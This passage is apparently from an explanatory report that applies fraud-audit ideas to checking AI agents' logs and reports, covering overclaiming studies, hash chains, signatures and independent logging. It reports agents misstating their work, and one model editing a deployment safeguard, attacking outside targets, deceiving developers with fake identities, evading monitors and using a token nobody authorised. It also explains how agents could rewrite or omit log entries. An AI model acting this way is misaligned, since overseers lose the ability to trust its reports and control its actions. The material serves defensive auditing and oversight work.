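2. The company's controls bind the people below the managers, but not the managers themselves.
3. Nobody can predict which way round the controls a manager would take.

An auditor's good opinion of the managers cannot replace testing, because a dishonest director can produce the same books as an honest one. That opinion probably also rests partly on years of books that looked clean.

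ISA 240 used to require auditors to remain sceptical "notwithstanding" their past experience of management's honesty. The revised version drops the phrase. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025), a staff paper from the board that writes the international standards, explains that mentioning past experience might weaken an auditor's scepticism. The board wants auditors to approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes".

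*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves a version of this argument for agents. Take the claim that a person approved every email the agent sent in March. The agent may have sent only two emails, both approved, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of its log. The log is identical either way, so someone who reads only the log must give the same verdict in both cases. Since "true" and "false" would each be wrong in one of them, the verdict has to be "undecidable".

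The proof assumes that the agent can leave things out of its log, and its standard is certainty. Most operators would settle for reasonable confidence. Evidence that the agent is honest adds to that confidence because it makes the third email less likely, but it doesn't help anyone tell from the log whether that email exists.

### The premises with and without write access

If the Harlow Paper agent can write to its log, it can alter the evidence at least as easily as the finance director can, since it doesn't need a bookkeeper's help. Even without that access, the agent writes its own final report.

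An agent's final report can be badly wrong even when the log is sound. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on five file-review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security problems. The study kept a full transcript of each run and compared it with the agent's report. It counted a file as covered if the agent had received even one line unique to that file.

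In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not cover every file. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent misled the user in its report, either by claiming a complete review or by not mentioning the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file.

Removing an agent's write access to its log gives the operator a sound log to check the agent's report against, although the report itself may still be unreliable. An auditor has no such record when a director controls the books.

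The premise about controls is less straightforward. An agent has no rank in the company, but if its tools can change the log, a rule against doing so is only an instruction, though instructions do help. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on how it tested the model, describes simulated cybersecurity challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute. Internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

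A technical control should work better than an instruction, as long as the agent can't change the control. In one of OpenAI's simulated engineering tasks, a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch of the code. Astra edited the deployment script to allow an exception and then tried to deploy. An operator who wants to keep an agent from tampering with a log therefore has to protect the file's permissions as well as the file itself.

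The unpredictability of management override carries over to agents only in part, because the common kinds of misreporting are fairly predictable. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 339 false or unsupported claims that agents made in real conversations with developers and later conceded. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. The serious cases are harder to foresee. In the UK institute's simulations, for example, Astra created fake identities to deceive software developers into accepting malicious code. Removing write access blocks some ways around the controls, but the operator would have to think of the others in advance.

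The argument applies almost fully to an agent that can write to its log. If the agent can't, the argument applies mainly to the agent's own reports and to actions the log doesn't cover.

### How agents differ from managers

Paragraph 18 of the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISA 240 defines fraud as an intentional act that uses deception to obtain an unjust or illegal advantage. SWE-agent's missing tool calls did not fit this definition, and it is often unclear whether an agent intended anything when it gave a false account.

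Operators can do most of their checking without settling that question. Smyth and colleagues count a report as an overclaim if the agent's own transcript contradicts it, whatever the reason.

Intent still matters when choosing tests. According to paragraph 12 of the standard, procedures that detect error may not detect fraud. A test designed to find formatting bugs might miss an agent that was concealing something. After finding a fraud, auditors also reconsider evidence they already accepted, because a fraud is unlikely to be isolated. This is also sensible after finding a defect in a harness, since the same code will probably fail again in the same way.

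An agent that pays invoices on instruction looks more like a bookkeeper than a finance director. It has no authority over the people who check its work, and the operator can replace it. A bookkeeper who can secretly edit the ledger is still dangerous, but ordinary separation of duties guards against that much better than against a dishonest director.

On this view the operator is the manager, and an obedient agent may help the operator mislead others. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than its other recent models. When an operator's standing instructions, called the system prompt, direct it to assert things it knows to be false, it complies more often than they do. WorldCom's junior accountants were in a similar position when they posted entries on their superiors' orders.

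Some agents have subordinates, though. In the file-review tests, Claude Sonnet 5 passed work to other agents in 61 of 100 runs without being told to. An agent that assigns work, collects the results and writes the combined account is closer to a manager, particularly if it doesn't check what it receives. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on other agents' claims without verifying them.

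The most useful difference is that an operator can take away an agent's write access to its log. A company needs managers with authority over its accounts, so auditors mostly have to rely on detecting override afterwards. But an agent doesn't need to edit its own log to pay Harlow Paper. Dai and colleagues, for instance, used separate database permissions to keep their independent log out of the harness's reach. Where an operator can reasonably do something similar, it should usually do that first and keep the testing for the risks that remain.

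Finally, an operator may run thousands of copies of the same model, which may all share a fault. Smyth and colleagues found that each model tends to mislead in its own way. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned in 54 of its 82 incomplete reviews and falsely claimed full coverage in only 8. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews.

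When copies of a model share faults, testing a sample of runs reveals a lot about the rest, whereas testing one finance director reveals little about another. Shared faults are also a reason to be careful about using one copy to check another, because both might have the same blind spot, although the file-review tests did not measure this.

### If measured rates are low

The best argument against presuming the risk of override is that operators can measure how agents behave. An AI developer can run a model through roughly the equivalent of a thousand year-ends to see how often the accounts come out false, which auditors cannot do with a finance director.

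OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past internal coding tasks, using simulated tools. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for serious misbehaviour, meaning conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Anthropic reports serious misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, all of it aimed at finishing the user's task. It found no long-running deception or evasion of oversight.

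At OpenAI's rate, an operator with 1,000 runs a day would see fewer than one serious case a day. If an automatic check caught every such case and wrongly flagged only 1% of the other runs, it would raise about ten false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 17 would be real. The staff might reasonably stop reading them. Operators could also object to presuming the risk as auditors do, because auditors can't measure it, whereas operators can and it turns out to be tiny.

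This is a good argument for not investigating every run, but it uses the wrong rate. OpenAI's 0.063% is the rate for severe misbehaviour of all kinds, and most misreporting is milder. The same monitor flagged 13.62% of Astra's tasks at the two lower severity levels, which include overstated confidence and overclaimed success along with other problems.

Studies that look specifically at misreporting find higher rates:

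- *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions.
- Yang and colleagues checked 435 real work reports and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%.
- The misleading reports in the file-review tests come to about 55% of all runs.
- *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which concerns papers written by AI research agents, cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

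These figures differ so much because they measure different things. The 37% includes reports that are mostly accurate but contain one claim that goes beyond the evidence, and the 55% comes from long reviews in which agents often skipped files. An operator whose agents do short, simple tasks may see much lower rates. But the low figures for severe misbehaviour are not evidence that misreporting is rare in general.

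The 0.063% also depends partly on evidence that Astra itself produces. The monitor judged Astra by its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information there. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded.

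Astra's reasoning also showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. After OpenAI removed the tasks where either model showed such suspicion, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra is therefore probably better behaved than Sol, but its true rate is less certain than one would expect from the number of tasks.

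Rates can also change quickly from one model to the next. In a simulated research task run by the testing organisation Apollo Research, Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. An operator could not have predicted this large improvement from Sol's results, and the rate might rise with the next model.

Presuming the risk also takes less work than assumed in the objection. Auditors presume it once per audit, not once per journal entry, and then select which entries to test. An operator could likewise presume the risk in every deployment where the agent can write to its log, and then choose which runs to examine.

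The amount of testing can vary with the risk of override, which is higher in some companies than in others (paragraph A117 of the standard). An operator can likewise do more testing on agents that move money than on agents that organize calendars.

A simple sum gives a starting point. If a check always finds the problem and lets the operator avoid the loss, it is worth making when

chance of a problem × loss it would cause > cost of the check

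Suppose having a person review a run costs £20. If the chance of a problem is 0.063%, the review is worth it only when the possible loss exceeds about £32,000. At 2%, the threshold falls to £1,000. A £1,200 payment to Harlow Paper falls between the two thresholds, so whether to review it depends on the rate, and neither rate comes from agents that pay invoices. The company has to examine some of its own runs to learn its rate, so it shouldn't cut testing to zero, however low the published rates are.

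When an agent has no write access to its log, the risk of tampering is more like the risk of fraud in revenue, which auditors presume but can rebut. If the operator can show that neither the agent nor its tools can change the log or its permissions, it can reasonably drop the tests for edited entries. It should still test the agent's final reports if people rely on them.

### Carrying the procedures over

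All seven procedures below are standard practice in auditing. In the last column, "established" means AI developers or users already do something similar with agents. "Inference" means the procedure follows from the audit comparison but is not yet routine for agents.

| Audit procedure | Counterpart for an agent | Standing for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Test journal entries | Select log entries and trace each one to outside evidence, such as the bank's record of a payment | Inference, though researchers have tested similar checks |
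| Check that the list of entries is complete | Start from an outside record and look for each event in the log | Inference, though Dai and colleagues have tested it |
| Test entries at the end of the period | Compare the agent's final report with the log | Established in developers' tests and in research |
| Compare past estimates with what happened | Compare the agent's judgement of its own success with later outcomes | Inference |
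| Question unusual transactions | Look for actions outside the task and ask who authorised them | Established at OpenAI, which monitors for them |
| Make tests unpredictable | Vary which runs to check, and how, without notice | Inference |
| Ask people about unusual entries | Ask the agent what it did, then check the answer | Established among users, but unreliable |

An agent's final report is comparable to a manager's year-end entries because the agent has information about which parts of the task failed by the end of a run, just as the manager can see the year's results.

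Yang and colleagues built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the record of the run. It scored 93.06% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports, about 13 points higher than simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims. But the detector relies on the record being accurate, so if the agent can edit its log to match its report, the report will pass the check.

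Later outcomes can reveal errors in an agent's report that a comparison with the log would miss. In one conversation that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent changed some code and reported that the change ensured certain database tables would exist. A log of the agent's actions would have supported its claim to have made the change. But when the user restarted the server, the same errors came back, because the agent's code discarded every instruction meant to create a table.

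An operator could keep a list of the tasks that its agents reported as successful and check a month later which bugs had returned or which suppliers had complained. If an agent often reports success on tasks that failed but rarely reports failure on tasks that worked, its reports are biased, just as a manager's estimates are when their errors mostly run in one direction. The IAASB notes that management bias can be unintentional, so an operator can use this test without deciding what the agent meant to do.

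Auditors ask whether an unusual transaction had a business purpose. When an agent takes an unusual action, the equivalent is to ask whether the task needed it and whether anyone had allowed it. In one of OpenAI's simulated tasks, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. Reading the messages may have helped with the task, but nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted Astra to take the token.

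The case for unpredictable checks is a little different for agents than for employees. Employees learn an auditor's habits over several years, while an agent may start each run with no memory of the last one. But a coding agent may be able to read the code that checks it, and knowing the rules can help it evade the check. When Dai and colleagues gave a model the rules of their log check, it found a gap that let some fabricated entries through. Astra also became suspicious in simulated tasks, which is another reason to check real runs without notice rather than rely only on staged tests.

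Asking the agent is easy, and it sometimes works. Yang and colleagues collected 297 cases in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted the claim was false or corrected it. They selected only cases that ended this way, so the collection doesn't show how often agents do this. But in Apollo's tests, Astra repeated some false claims when a human asked follow-up questions, and one of the agents in OpenAI's October incidents denied removing a monitor.

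ISA 240 (Revised) says auditors may need to corroborate managers' answers with information from other sources, and operators should do the same with agents' answers. An agent's denial is very weak evidence on its own, but an admission gives the operator something specific to check in the records.

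## What hash chains and signatures prove about a log

An operator who checks an agent's answers against its log first needs to know that nobody has changed the log. A hash chain can help show this, roughly as totals do for a company's accounts. It takes little computation and detects later edits well, but it can't detect entries that were false when written or events that were never logged.

### How a hash chain works

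A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one digit gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32-byte fingerprints, usually written as 64 characters. The designs in this section all assume that nobody can find two different pieces of data with the same fingerprint.

In a hash chain, each fingerprint covers one entry together with the fingerprint before it. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, give the classic form, which in slightly different symbols is:

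hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ || eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, H is the hash function, and || means joining two pieces of data end to end. The chain starts from a fixed value h₀, such as a row of zeros. Each fingerprint depends on its own entry and the previous fingerprint, so the last one depends on every entry in the log.

Suppose purchase order 88 was for only £1,100, and the harness logged the Harlow Paper run correctly in four entries. The fingerprints below are made up and shortened to four characters.

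| Entry | What the harness logged | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 read £1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 417: £1,200 due | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Looked up purchase order 88: £1,100 agreed | 9c07 | 51be |
| 3 | Paid Harlow Paper £1,200 | e2d4 | 08fa |
| 4 | Marked invoice 417 as paid | 77b3 | c61e |

The agent later changes the £1,100 in entry 2 to £1,200 but doesn't change the fingerprints. To verify the log, a reader starts at the top and recomputes each fingerprint. Entry 1 gives 3fa1, which matches. Entry 2 now gives 51be, but the log has 9c07, so verification fails. If the agent replaces 9c07 with 51be, entry 2 passes, but verification fails at entry 3 because 51be joined to entry 3 gives 08fa, which doesn't match the recorded fingerprint.

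The agent can keep recomputing fingerprints to the end of the log. The formula is public and involves no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can replace all three fingerprints and make the whole chain verify. A longer log offers little more protection. In *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft logging format for AI agents, Sharif (2026) estimates that a record takes about 0.1 milliseconds to prepare for hashing and 0.01 milliseconds to hash. At that speed, rebuilding a chain of a thousand entries takes about a tenth of a second.

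A checkpoint solves this problem. Suppose the harness sent the last fingerprint, 77b3, to someone outside the agent's control at 10:07. The rewritten log ends in c61e, so comparing the two exposes the change. The checkpoint holder needs to keep only those few characters and doesn't need to see the entries. One checkpoint won't reveal which entry changed, but a series of them narrows it down.

A checkpoint only protects what was in the log when someone took it. If the agent had changed entry 2 at 10:05, the 10:07 checkpoint would match the false version.

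Suppose the agent emailed the invoice to an outside address at 10:05 and the harness never logged it. Entry 4 still follows entry 3 with a correct fingerprint, so the chain verifies and the checkpoint matches. The fingerprints only link entries to one another, so the unlogged email leaves no gap. Numbering the entries wouldn't help, because the harness gives the next number to whatever it writes next.

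### Who holds the key

A keyed chain makes the fingerprints harder to rebuild. The harness computes each one, called a message authentication code, from the entry, the previous fingerprint and a secret key. Someone who can edit the file but doesn't have the key can't compute valid replacements.

This helps only if the agent cannot access the key. If the agent's tools run under the same user account as the harness, they may be able to read the key as easily as the log. Anyone who verifies the codes also needs the key, and could use it to forge them. Holt and Seamons (2005), in *Logcrypt*, showed how to separate creating a log from verifying it, so that members of the public can check a log they cannot write to.

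Digital signatures use a private key to sign a text and a matching public key to check the signature. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but it doesn't prove that the text is true.

In Sharif's format, signatures are optional and use the agent's own private key. They would stop a storage company from altering the log undetected, but an agent with access to that key could rewrite an entry and sign it again. *AGTP-LOG* (2026) is a separate draft on the website of the IETF, the body that sets internet standards. In it, the platform that operates the log signs the statements, so an agent cannot forge the signature. The agent might still be able to keep an action from reaching the platform.

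### Forward integrity

If an attacker takes over the machine that holds the key to an ordinary keyed chain, they can rewrite the log back to its first entry. In 1997, the cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee defined a stronger property, forward integrity. A log has it if someone who takes over the machine today can't change entries from before today without being detected.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, describe a computationally cheap way to achieve this, and an earlier version of their work, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps. The logging machine begins with a secret key and shares it with a trusted machine elsewhere. After each entry, it computes the next key from the current one and destroys the current one:

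Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ)

A hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so someone who steals key A₄ can work out A₅ and A₆, but not A₃. The trusted machine still has the first key, so it can work out all the others and check every entry.

Suppose a malicious instruction in a supplier's email leads the agent to take over the harness at 10:05, after the third entry. By then the harness has destroyed the first three keys and holds only A₄. The agent can't produce a valid code for a changed entry 2, but it can write whatever it likes from entry 4 onwards. The protection has a small gap, because each entry is exposed from when the harness writes it until it destroys that entry's key.

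The agent could also delete the log. Schneier and Kelsey point out that cryptography can't prevent this, and that prevention requires something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout. Their scheme makes deletion detectable, because the trusted machine received the log's first key and so has evidence that the log existed. When the log ends properly, the logging machine writes a closing entry and destroys the last key, so someone who gains access afterwards can't cut the log short and forge a new closing entry.

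Forward integrity is useful against an agent that goes wrong partway through a run, but much less so against one that could access the harness's memory from the start, because that agent could have copied the first key.

Schneier and Kelsey designed their scheme for machines that are often offline. They note that a machine with a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine could send each log entry there as soon as it is written. Most agents need a network connection to reach their model anyway, so their operators can often use this simpler method.

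### Tree-structured logs

Crosby and Wallach treat the logger as untrusted throughout and rely on auditors to keep checking it. This less trusting assumption suits agents better. Repeated checking makes the amount of data per check important, and a plain chain requires a lot. To prove that an old entry belongs to a log, the logger has to supply every fingerprint between that entry and the checkpoint. In a log of a million entries, that averages half a million fingerprints, or 16 megabytes at 32 bytes each.

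A tree needs far fewer. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the idea with four records. The logger hashes each record, hashes the first two fingerprints together and the last two together, then hashes those two results into one top fingerprint. Changing any record changes the top fingerprint.

To prove that record 2 is in the log, the logger supplies the record, the fingerprint of record 1, and the combined fingerprint of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2 to get its fingerprint, combines that with record 1's fingerprint, combines the result with the fingerprint of records 3 and 4, and compares the final result with a checkpoint of the top fingerprint.

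Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Crosby and Wallach number entries from zero and give the depth of a tree whose last entry is number n as

d = ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a million entries fit in a tree of depth 20. A proof contains at most 2d fingerprints, here 40, which is about 1.3 kilobytes at 32 bytes each. In their own test on 80 million events, the tree produced a proof of about 3 kilobytes where a chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

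The same structure can prove that today's log still begins with all of yesterday's entries, so an auditor can detect whether the logger has rewritten any of them. The auditor needs only yesterday's checkpoint, today's checkpoint and a short proof.

The tree can also help an auditor check that a list has no missing entries. Each branch can carry a summary of the entries below it, such as the largest payment, and the fingerprints protect that summary too. If an auditor asks for every payment above £1,000, the logger can skip the branches with only smaller payments and prove that it left out nothing that matched. A finance director with such a ledger couldn't hand over 39 suspicious entries and hide the fortieth. But the proof covers only payments in the log, and it works only if whoever submitted each entry labelled it correctly.

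Hash chains and signatures reveal tampering only if somebody checks the log. If the logger knows that nobody will ever audit a checkpoint, it can tamper freely with the entries it covers. Auditors also need to compare their checkpoints with one another, because a dishonest operator could show one valid log to the bank and another to the auditor. Publishing each checkpoint publicly makes this harder, and Crosby and Wallach suggest using a newspaper.

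### Timestamps and current proposals for agents

A timestamping authority can also fix a checkpoint. It receives a fingerprint of the log, adds the time and signs both. The stamp proves that the log existed in that form by that time. If the log had no entry 2 when the authority stamped it at 10:30 but had one at 11:00, somebody added the entry between those times, whatever time it carries. The authority stamps any fingerprint it receives, so the stamp doesn't prove that the entries are true.

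Most current proposals for agent logs combine these older methods. Sharif's draft links each record to the one before with SHA-256 and allows timestamps from an outside authority. The draft recommends requesting timestamps in batches, because each request takes around 50 to 200 milliseconds. The August 2026 revision recommends that a component independent of the agent write the records in more trusted deployments, because an agent that records itself could omit or alter entries. The draft is an individual submission, so the IETF has not adopted it as a standard.

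In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and tested a system that chains events and groups every 100 into a tree. It posts a fingerprint covering that tree and the previous batches to a public blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain together. The researchers then tampered with a log of 10,000 artificial events at ten different positions.

| Tampering | Chain only | Chain and trees | Chain, trees and blockchain |
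|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 90% detected | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an event | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping events | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Presenting a second version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain missed edits and deletions at the last position because this design stores each event's fingerprint in the next event, and no event follows the last one. The bottom row is the most relevant to an agent that controls its log, because the second version has its own valid fingerprints, just as a log does after the agent rebuilds the chain. Only a copy of the original fingerprint held elsewhere can expose that version.

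Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that posting to the blockchain in batches of 100 events costs $2.30 per 100,000 events, based on measured usage and assumed fees on a low-cost network. At one event per second, this leaves the newest events without an outside checkpoint for up to 100 seconds. Batches of 1,000 would cut the cost to about 23 cents but lengthen that gap to about 17 minutes. The researchers think a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties to a dispute have agreed on one beforehand.

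They also explicitly exclude completeness from the system's goals. If an action bypasses the recorder, no later layer can show that it happened.

### A chain that caught everything and a chain that caught nothing

Two experiments from 2026 seem to disagree about how well chains work.

| | Fernandez | Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who falsified the log | An attacker without the secret key | The harness that wrote the log and computed the chain |
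| When | After the entries were in the log | While writing them |
| Cases the chain detected | 500 of 500 | 0 of 28 |

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested a keyed chain on a log of people's decisions about whether a halted agent could resume. The test altered ten-entry logs in five ways, a hundred times each. The alterations included changing a middle entry, deleting it, and swapping the first two entries. The most elaborate forged the first entry's code and copied the forgery into the second entry so that the two would appear consistent. Every altered log failed verification, because the attacker couldn't produce a valid code without the key.

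None of the five methods removed entries from the end. Doing so would leave a shorter log in which every remaining code was still correct, so the perfect score is not evidence that missing final entries would be detected.

Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to the coding harness aider's own log, then made aider falsify the log as it ran. Aider left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in another 14, but the chain still verified in all 28 runs.

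This result follows from how a chain works. The harness computed correct fingerprints for false entries, and nobody changed the entries afterwards. More tests or a longer key would give the same result. The 28 runs mainly show that adding a chain to an existing harness does not make its record true. They don't show how often harnesses write false entries, since the researchers forced this one to.

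The two results are consistent because Fernandez's chain protected entries from later tampering, whereas in the aider test the program writing the log was at fault. An agent that edits its log after the event resembles Fernandez's attacker, provided it can't get the key, while an agent that controls what the harness writes resembles the altered aider.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that comparing the records with a log kept outside the harness caught all 28 unfaithful ones, 14 with missing replies and 14 with an invented sentence. Reading the records alone was less reliable. Dai and colleagues asked two models whether each record was a faithful account of its run. Claude Sonnet 5 called 7 of the 14 records with missing replies unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek V4 called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. Sonnet 5 flagged all 14 invented sentences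 when asked directly, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report every time.

### Why a verified log cannot prove that it is complete

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* turns this limit into a proof, using the earlier claim that a person approved every email the agent sent in March. Its model has two kinds of writer:

- The audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may sign them. It can leave out an action, but it never records one that it didn't take.
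- An independent writer, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately records what passes through it. The audited party can't alter or forge its records.

A "world" is a possible history of March, including all the records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for judging the claim takes some of the records as input and returns "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". The rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

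**Lemma 1.** If a sound rule reads the same records in two worlds, and the claim is true in one and false in the other, the rule returns "undecidable" in both.

The proof is the earlier argument about the March emails. In that example, the agent's log holds the same two approved emails, a and b, whether or not the agent also sent a third without approval. So the rule must return the same verdict in both cases, and "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one of them.

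**Corollary 1.** Suppose that, in every world, the agent could have taken one more action that breaks the policy without changing any independent record that the rule reads. Then a sound rule never returns "supported".

If the claim is false, "supported" would be wrong. If the claim is true, it would be false in a second world with one more email that nobody approved and that the agent left out of its log. The rule reads the same records in both worlds, so by Lemma 1 it has to return "undecidable". The condition always holds when the rule reads only the audited party's own records.

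**Corollary 3.** Under the same condition, adding signatures, hash chains and independent checkpoints of the agent's entries doesn't allow the rule to return "supported".

The fingerprints depend only on the entries. Since the log has the same two entries, a and b, in both worlds, it can have the same fingerprints, signatures and checkpoint, and all of them verify. This applies even if the checkpoint's holder is trustworthy, because that person only received a fingerprint of a and b.

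The assumption that the agent never invents entries is generous, and the agent did invent them in half of the aider runs. The argument against the verified log would hold even without this assumption, because the two worlds in the example would still be possible.

The assumption that the agent never invents entries matters more for proving a claim false. Suppose the agent's log contains an email, and a complete, independent record of approvals shows no approval for it. Under that assumption, the email was real and unapproved, so the claim is false. A checkpoint helps because it stops the agent from quietly removing the email once someone starts asking about it. A chained log can therefore be good evidence against the agent that wrote it, even though it can't clear that agent.

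An operator could try to make omission harder instead. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest, as future work, running the recorder in protected hardware that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. An auditor could then confirm that nobody had modified or disabled the recorder. Any action that bypassed the recorder would still be missing from the log, and the auditor would have to trust the hardware.

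The other solution is to make the condition in Corollary 1 false. If every outgoing email has to pass through a gateway that the agent doesn't control, the third email changes the gateway's log, and the two worlds no longer look the same. The gateway has to be the only route out, because if the agent could send the third email by an unrecorded route, the two worlds would look the same again.

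## Checking the agent's log against one it does not write

Comparing an agent's log with a separate one, such as a mail gateway's, requires installing the gateway, storing more records and matching the two sets. This is more work than having someone read the agent's log carefully for signs of tampering, but in the tests so far, neither people nor AI models could reliably detect tampering that way.

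### Why a more careful reader is not enough

Dai and colleagues gave three AI models the 115 pairs of coding records that their human annotators had judged. Each pair was an original and a copy in which the researchers had removed, rewritten or invented one item, such as a tool call or its output. The models read one record at a time and decided whether someone had altered it.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean originals flagged | Difference |
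|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56 of 115 (49%) | 6 of 115 (5%) | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 of 115 (85%) | 48 of 115 (42%) | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 56 of 115 (49%) | 23 of 115 (20%) | 33 |
| Human panel, by majority | 42 of 115 (37%) | 11 of 115 (10%) | 31 |

Gemini caught the most altered copies, but mostly because it flagged records more readily in general. It also flagged far more clean records, and the difference between how often it flagged altered copies and clean ones is the same as Claude Sonnet 5's.

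If an agent altered 10 of its 1,000 logs, Claude Sonnet 5 would, at these rates, catch about five of them and wrongly flag about 52 others. Gemini would catch eight or nine and wrongly flag about 413.

All three models caught invented items more often than omissions. DeepSeek V4 flagged 80% of the copies with an invented item but only 22% of those with a missing item, barely more than the 20% of clean records it flagged.

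A model can flag a large share of faulty runs without detecting any faults. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the runs of a simulated customer-support agent, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. For four kinds of fault, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the faultless run. A model that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the faultless versions of the same runs exactly as often.

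When the same model could read every step and had instructions to check each one, it caught all 200 of these faults and flagged none of the 100 clean runs. Careful reading can therefore work very well when the log contains evidence of a fault, but it can't find a fault if the agent has left that evidence out.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, describe a real case of missing evidence. Their software dropped every tool call when it converted records of agent runs into text for AI judges, so 53 of the 60 steps that the judges had to assess were blank. None of the five judge set-ups identified what was missing. One abstained at least once on every blank step when the text ended at that step, which might have prompted a person to investigate. The other four sometimes abstained but also marked many blank steps as errors, including steps that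 had been correct. The judges could answer only "yes", "no" or "cannot decide", so they had no direct way to report a damaged record.

Reading a log is still useful for finding out what went wrong. Given the harness's record, the three models in Dai and colleagues' main experiment correctly named the coding fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when given only the final code. But they overestimated how well the record supported their answers. Each model had to quote its evidence and mark whether anything beyond the agent's own words backed it up. Gemini marked 96% of its quotations as backed up, but a mechanical check of who wrote each passage put the figure at 41%. The figures were 94% and 48% for DeepSeek V4, and 87% and 69% for Claude Sonnet 5.

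In the Harlow Paper case, a reader who mistakes the agent's statement "purchase order checked, amounts match" for proof that the amounts matched won't look for a second source.

Giving the models an independent log as well hardly changed how often they named the fault in those runs. The researchers used a program to compare the two logs for alterations, and didn't test whether the independent log helped the models spot them.

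### Where a second writer can sit

The component that writes the independent log must sit where the harness cannot bypass it. Every harness must call a model and act on something outside itself, so an operator can record at either point. The system that receives the action may also keep its own record.

| Position | What it records about the Harlow Paper payment | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Between the harness and the model | The model's request to pay £1,200, and the result the harness passed back | Whether the payment tool ran and what it really returned |
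| Between the harness and its environment | The tool that ran, with its arguments and result | Requests the harness refused before running anything |
| In the system that receives the action | The £1,200 payment in the bank's records | Earlier steps, such as looking up the purchase order |

On the model side, the second log usually comes from a logging proxy, a program that relays the traffic and keeps a copy. Dai and colleagues used one to find the calls that SWE-agent had refused and left out of its record. A log of the tools that ran would not have included those calls.

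Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe an environment-side design from Oracle, the software company. It has three recorders:

- a wrapper around each tool server, which logs every request and response
- a recorder for the commands that the agent runs in a shell
- a watcher that logs which files the agent creates, changes or deletes

The agent can read these logs but not change them. After each session, a program compares them with the agent's own account and scores the account from 0 to 1. In one example, an agent reported searching in the Montreal region, but its tool call had specified Ashburn, a discrepancy that its account alone would not have revealed.

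Vispute and Kadam have not published how often their design catches such errors. The shell recorder covers only commands that pass through the shell, so it could miss a program that a Python script starts directly, though the file watcher might still pick up what that program did.

Some designs produce signed receipts for tool calls, but their value as evidence depends on which program signs them. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the tools signs a receipt for each call with a key that the model cannot access. If the model claims to have searched a mailbox and cites a receipt that doesn't exist, the software can detect the false claim immediately. But that software does the harness's job, so if it is faulty, it could skip a receipt or sign a false one. This design guards against false claims by the model, but it doesn't give the operator a second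 log, written by a separate program, to check the harness's records against.

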